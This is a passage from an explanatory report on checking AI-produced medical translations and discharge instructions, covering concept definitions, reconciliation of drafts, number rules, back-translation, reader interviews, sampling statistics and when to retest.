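| Human reconciliation | Every sentence | Flagged notes and a random sample, or every note if the law requires it | No drafts to merge; a person reads a random sample |
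| Rules for numbers and units | Against the source | Against the source, for every note | Against the prescription |
| Separate checker | Translation against source | Translation against source, for every note | Each claim against the concept definition |
| Back-translation | Every sentence | Flagged notes and the sample | Lets a clinician read a sample of answers |
| Reader interviews | Before release | On typical notes and recurring sentences | On typical answers |
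| Decision record | Item by item | Log of versions, flags and corrections | Log of versions, questions and answers |

### A concept definition in place of a source

Most checks in linguistic validation compare two texts, so they stop working when there is only one. A concept definition can fill the gap if it lists the facts readers must take away and the actions they must be able to carry out. For a course of antibiotics, it might include:

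- 1 tablet every 8 hours for 7 days
- finish all the tablets, even after feeling better
- take each tablet at least one hour before food or two hours after it
- what to do about a missed dose

The reviewer then checks that every fact on the list is in the text, to find omissions, and that every claim in the text comes from the list or the patient's record, to find invented claims.

*DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of check to test how well AI models explain discharge instructions. Eight models talked through 320 cases with a simulated patient, played by another model. A judge model then scored the conversations using a checklist with six areas, including new medicines, follow-up appointments and reasons to return to the hospital. Each main question is worth 1 point and each sub-question half a point, and the score excludes topics that don't apply to the patient.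 For a topic with one main question and two sub-questions, a model that misses one sub-question gets 1.5 of 2 points, or 0.75. The best model, GPT-5.5, averaged only 0.70.

To check for invented information, the judge split what the model had told the patient into single claims and rated each one twice. The first rating was whether the discharge note supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and the second was whether the claim was medically appropriate, questionable or harmful. Both ratings are necessary because advice to drink plenty of water may be sensible even if the note doesn't mention it, and a claim that repeats a wrong dose from the note would be supported but harmful.

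The conversations were in English, so translation doesn't explain the missing 30 percent. A model writing in Somali could leave out just as much and make language errors too. The method therefore seems promising for text without a source, but we are only inferring that it would work in other languages. The method also depends on the list, since nobody will notice if the text omits a warning that isn't on it.

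### One dosing instruction, step by step

Suppose a pharmacy wants to translate this instruction into Spanish: "Take 1 tablet every 8 hours for 7 days. You must finish all the tablets, even if you feel better. Take them on an empty stomach."

One model writes: "Tome 1 tableta cada 6 horas durante 7 días. Debería terminar todas las tabletas, aunque se sienta mejor. Tómelas en ayunas." This frequency gives four tablets a day instead of three. "Debería" ("should") weakens "must". "En ayunas" correctly translates "on an empty stomach", but it can also mean "before breakfast", so some patients may take one tablet in the morning and skip the others. A second model gets the frequency right but also writes "debería" and "en ayunas".

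| Step | Evidence | "Every 6 hours" | "Should finish" | "En ayunas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Concept definition | Inferred | Gives the right interval | Makes finishing compulsory | Gives the hours before and after food |
| 2. Two drafts from unrelated systems | Inferred | Caught, because the drafts differ | Missed | Missed |
| 3. Human reconciliation | Untested for two machine drafts | Caught, unless the editor keeps the wrong draft | May be caught | Probably missed |
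| 4. Rules for numbers and units | Tested | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 5. Separate source-and-target checker | Tested | Probably caught | Caught, if the question is specific | Probably missed |
| 6. Back-translation by a general system | Tested | Visible | Visible | Missed |
| 7. Reader interviews | Tested | Caught, if the answer key comes from the English | Caught, if someone asks about stopping early | Caught |
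| 8. Decision record | Untested | Keeps the correction | Keeps the correction | Keeps the correction |

Someone who knows the medicine, such as a pharmacist, should write the concept definition. It gives everyone later in the process a standard for judging the Spanish, though it doesn't catch errors by itself. If the pharmacist writes "one hour before food or two hours after it", a careful translator may avoid "en ayunas" from the start.

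The two drafts should come from different companies' models, in separate sessions. If the project can afford it, a person should write one of them, as McKown and colleagues recommend. The reconciler should look closely wherever the drafts differ, but shouldn't assume that matching passages are correct, because even unrelated models can make the same mistakes.

Human reviewers can catch wrong word choices in an AI translation. *Cosmin reporting guideline for studies on measurement properties of patient-reported outcome measures* (de Arruda, Terwee and colleagues, 2026) describes the translation of a guideline for researchers into Brazilian Portuguese. ChatGPT wrote one draft and a professional translator wrote the other, and two of the researchers settled the differences. For "construct", the trait a questionnaire measures, ChatGPT had written *construção*, which normally means building or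 construction, so they changed it to *construto*. ChatGPT then translated the merged text back into English, and the researchers sorted the discrepancies by type.

Five Brazilian experts reviewed the result. They mostly corrected grammar but also replaced the Portuguese name for patient-reported outcome measures, the guideline's main subject, because it wasn't the usual term. The merging and back-translation steps hadn't caught this problem, probably because the name translated back into normal English. The project shows that this way of working is practical, but it had no comparison group and no patients among its readers, so it doesn't show how many errors the method catches.

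Rules for numbers and units need few resources and did well in Oksanen's tests. Here, the program detects an 8 in the English and a 6 in the Spanish. It might miss a change from "twice a day" to "cada dos días" (every two days), because both contain a two. A rule for medicine labels should therefore convert each direction into doses per day before comparing them. It also needs the number words in each language, to read the Spanish "once" as 11.

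The separate checker should be a model that wrote neither draft. It should read the English and Spanish together and answer specific questions. In one part of Oksanen's study, a model judged whether an original English sentence and its back-translation had the same meaning, and it accepted most pairs in which "must" had become "should". A better question would be "Is finishing the tablets as compulsory in the Spanish as in the English?" Someone should also read the sentences the checker passes. Oksanen warns that reviewers may come to trust the label "same meaning" and skim those sentences.

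The back-translation should come from a general system, because one that Oksanen had trained on similar manuals hid most cases where the translation had weakened an obligation. The English from a general system will probably include "every 6 hours" and "you should finish", which anyone at the pharmacy can compare with the original. But "en ayunas" will come back as "on an empty stomach", which matches the original exactly, so the comparison won't reveal any problem with that phrase.

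The remaining step is the interviews, which Cibelli Hibben and de Jong, in *Cognitive Interviewing*, point out can test instructions and consent forms as well as questionnaires. Asking "Is this clear?" would be useless here, because a reader who takes the sentence to mean "before breakfast" finds it clear. The interviewer could instead ask, "You take the first tablet at 7 in the morning. When do you take the next two?" An answer of "tomorrow and the day after, before breakfast" would reveal the problem, and the pharmacy could then change the wording to "al menos una hora antes de comer o dos horas después" and test it on new readers.

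The interviewer should also ask readers how they would word the text themselves. *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of a Naturalness Probe*, from the translation company RWS, notes that patients occasionally find a translation understandable and equivalent but not natural.

Lumanity's *Toward more transparent reporting and interpretable thresholds for cognitive debriefing* notes that regulators don't consistently specify a pass mark, so the project should set its own before the interviews. For instructions, it could use the European leaflet test's mark of 16 correct readers out of 20. For a dose, it might well want a stricter mark.

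The decision record should contain the drafts, the flags, the readers' answers and the reason for each change. Without this record, the next translator may restore "en ayunas" because it's shorter. de Arruda and colleagues published their prompts in full and reported that they used the default settings and translated each segment once. But they named the model only as "ChatGPT 4.0", used through a website, so nobody can tell which version they tested. The record should also include the model's full version name and the date.

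### What simulated readers can replace

Interviews are the slowest step, and having a model play the patients could save time. Trojacka, Przybek-Skrzypecka and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for In Silico Development and Simulation*, had a model write a questionnaire for cataract patients and generate 500 patient profiles to try it on. A simulated reader can replace a patient only if it misreads what patients misread, and so far the evidence mostly suggests that it doesn't.

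Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, compared models with 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 who had answered questions about short texts. The pupils got 69 percent right. Six models, each told to answer like a typical fifth-grader who may make mistakes, got 96 to 99 percent. Random guessing produced a spread of scores closer to the pupils' than any of these models did. Results were more realistic when a special system for reading tests limited how much of the text a model could remember.

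Follow-up questions may make the problem worse. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated pupils who were supposed to have particular misconceptions. They retested moments in subtraction lessons when GPT-5.3-chat had shown knowledge its pupil shouldn't have. The model made the same kind of error 62 percent of the time when given only the teacher's question, and 70 to 90 percent of the time when also given the earlier conversation, depending on how the researchers presented it. These aren't general error rates, because the researchers chose moments when the model had already failed. But the same effect may occur in debriefing interviews, where someone also keeps asking what the reader means.

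Using a better model to play the patient may not help. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) found that models' errors were most like people's when the models were neither very weak nor very strong. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4, a much older model, with 96 people who read hospital discharge summaries. GPT-4's answers to factual questions matched those of more educated readers 88 percent of the time, but matched those of less educated readers, who most need clear instructions, only 72 percent of the time. A current model would probably work out from "every 8 hours" that the tablets can't all be taken before breakfast, so the check would miss the problem with "en ayunas".

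Simulations are more useful before the interviews. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) reports a test on 20 questions with deliberate flaws. In the best setup, a model simulating the interviews found 75 percent of the known problems, with few false alarms. Checking a 20-item questionnaire took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. A team could first fix the flaws the model finds, then use its real interviews to look for problems that are harder to predict.

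Simulated answers can also help researchers choose questions. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) recorded GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 new questions before people in the Baltimore area answered them, so the model could not have memorized the results. It ranked the questions fairly well by average answer (a correlation of 0.71) but much less well by how much the answers varied (0.31). A team could use such predictions to spot questions for which nearly everyone will choose the same option. Bafna and colleagues did not test whether the model understood or misunderstood questions as people do.

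Another option is to have a chatbot interview the patients. Hinck, King and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Evidence that Respondents Understand Your Survey Questions?*, built a chatbot that asks real survey respondents how they understood a question. They report large gaps between what researchers meant and what respondents understood in some of the most common survey questions. A chatbot could interview 100 patients as easily as eight. If a phrase misleads 3 percent of readers, 100 interviews have a 95 percent chance of including at least one misled reader (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰), compared with 22 percent for eight.

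McKown and colleagues advise against letting AI do these interviews. *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes* is more optimistic but calls for rigorous evaluation of the results. A sensible trial would have human interviewers and a chatbot interview similar patients about a translation with planted errors, and count how many errors each method exposes. Patients who can't type or don't have a suitable device would still need a human interviewer.

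### Sampling a stream of texts

A hospital can run the automatic checks on every discharge note, but it needs another way to find out what they miss. Bilingual reviewers can read a random sample. As with interviews, if a share *p* of all sentences contains a serious error, the chance that *n* sampled sentences contain none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

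(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If reviewers find no errors in 300 sentences, the hospital can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1 percent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 error-free sentences. If the reviewers find one error in *n* sentences, the limit is about 4.7 / *n*, or 1.6 percent for 300 sentences. The hospital should set the sample size beforehand so that nobody keeps sampling until the result looks good.

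If 1 percent of sentences contain an error and errors are spread at random, about 26 percent of 30-sentence notes will contain at least one. It's therefore better to sample whole notes than individual sentences. If 300 sampled notes contain no serious error, fewer than about 1 percent of all notes are likely to have one. Checking 300 notes would take 35 hours per language at 7 minutes each, the average editing time in the study by Brewster and colleagues.

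The calculation is correct only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80 percent, the limit for 300 clean notes rises from 1 to 1.25 percent. The hospital can estimate the share they notice by planting a few errors in the sample and removing them afterwards. It also needs a separate sample for each language.

The formula is standard statistics, but applying it to AI discharge notes is an inference. A good result describes the system as a whole and doesn't guarantee that a particular patient's note is correct. It also doesn't replace the human review that US law requires for critical texts, though it can show how many errors reviewers should expect.

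An AI model may return no translation for some notes. In the study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, a content filter blocked two of Kimi K2's 176 translations, probably because of words for body parts or diseases. A hospital needs to send these notes to a human translator automatically, or patients with sensitive diagnoses may go home without instructions.

### When to test again

A clean sample applies only to the system that produced it. The hospital should test again whenever:

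- the model changes, including when a vendor updates it under the same name
- someone changes the prompt, the glossary or the settings
- someone retrains the checker or the back-translator
- the hospital adds a language or a new type of note
- a patient or staff member reports a serious error

Small changes in the model or its setup can affect the results. *LLMs for survey pretesting* found that structured prompts that worked well on some models did poorly on another. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 broke character slightly more often in conversations when they increased its reasoning effort. Oksanen trained the same checker three times on the same data with different random starting points, and the three versions caught between 40 and 86 percent of the unit errors.

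The quickest retest uses a stored set of notes with planted errors and shows within hours whether the automatic checks still work. The hospital then needs a new random sample to see what the new model gets wrong. If it requires 300 notes with no serious error, these are the chances that a new model will pass:

| True share of notes with a serious error | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
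| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

This test rarely passes a bad model, but it also rejects a quarter of the models that make only one serious error in 1,000 notes. A hospital that finds this too strict can allow one error in a sample of about 475 notes while keeping the limit at 1 percent. Between changes, reviewers could read ten notes a week, reaching 300 in about seven months, which might reveal a slow decline.

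### The cost of delay

Checking takes time, and some patients will get no translation while they wait. Anyaegbuna and colleagues note that 27.3 million US residents prefer a language other than English, and cite a survey in which 57 percent of US physicians were using AI translation or planned to within a year. Professional translation is expensive and often not available in time, especially for discharge papers and less common languages, so without a machine translation many patients would probably get the text only in English.

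Whether to wait depends on the error rates. Suppose that 20 percent of patients make a serious mistake if they have only the English, 4 percent with a machine translation that has passed the automatic checks, and 2 percent with one that a person has also corrected. The correction takes two days, and the treatment lasts seven. These are invented figures for the average share of patients making a mistake on any day:

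| What the patient gets | Average share making a mistake |
|---|---|
| English for two days, then the corrected translation | 7.1% |
| Machine translation for all seven days | 4.0% |
| Machine translation at once, corrected after two days | 2.6% |

With these numbers, the hospital should give patients the machine translation and send the correction later, much as HHS allows in an emergency. But if the machine translation caused 30 percent of patients to make a mistake, which is conceivable in a language like Somali, waiting would be better. The example also assumes that the hospital can reach patients at home and that they will act on the correction.

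A wrong translation can be worse than none. Patients who can't read an English discharge sheet know it and may ask a relative or call the hospital, but those given a fluent, incorrect Spanish sheet have no reason to ask. Studies of discharge instructions have mostly compared machine translations with professional ones, so they don't show how patients would have managed with only the English. A hospital where many patients get only English could compare them with patients who get a machine translation by asking both groups when they will take their next tablet.

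Some of the delay is avoidable. The number rules and the checker take seconds, so they can run before the patient leaves. Sentences that recur in many notes, such as the one about finishing the tablets, can go through the whole procedure in advance, including the interviews. An on-call translator then has to check only the new sentences, starting with doses and warnings. Skipping steps is harder to justify in a clinical trial, because the patients don't depend on the questionnaire for their treatment and the sponsor usually knows months ahead which languages it will need.
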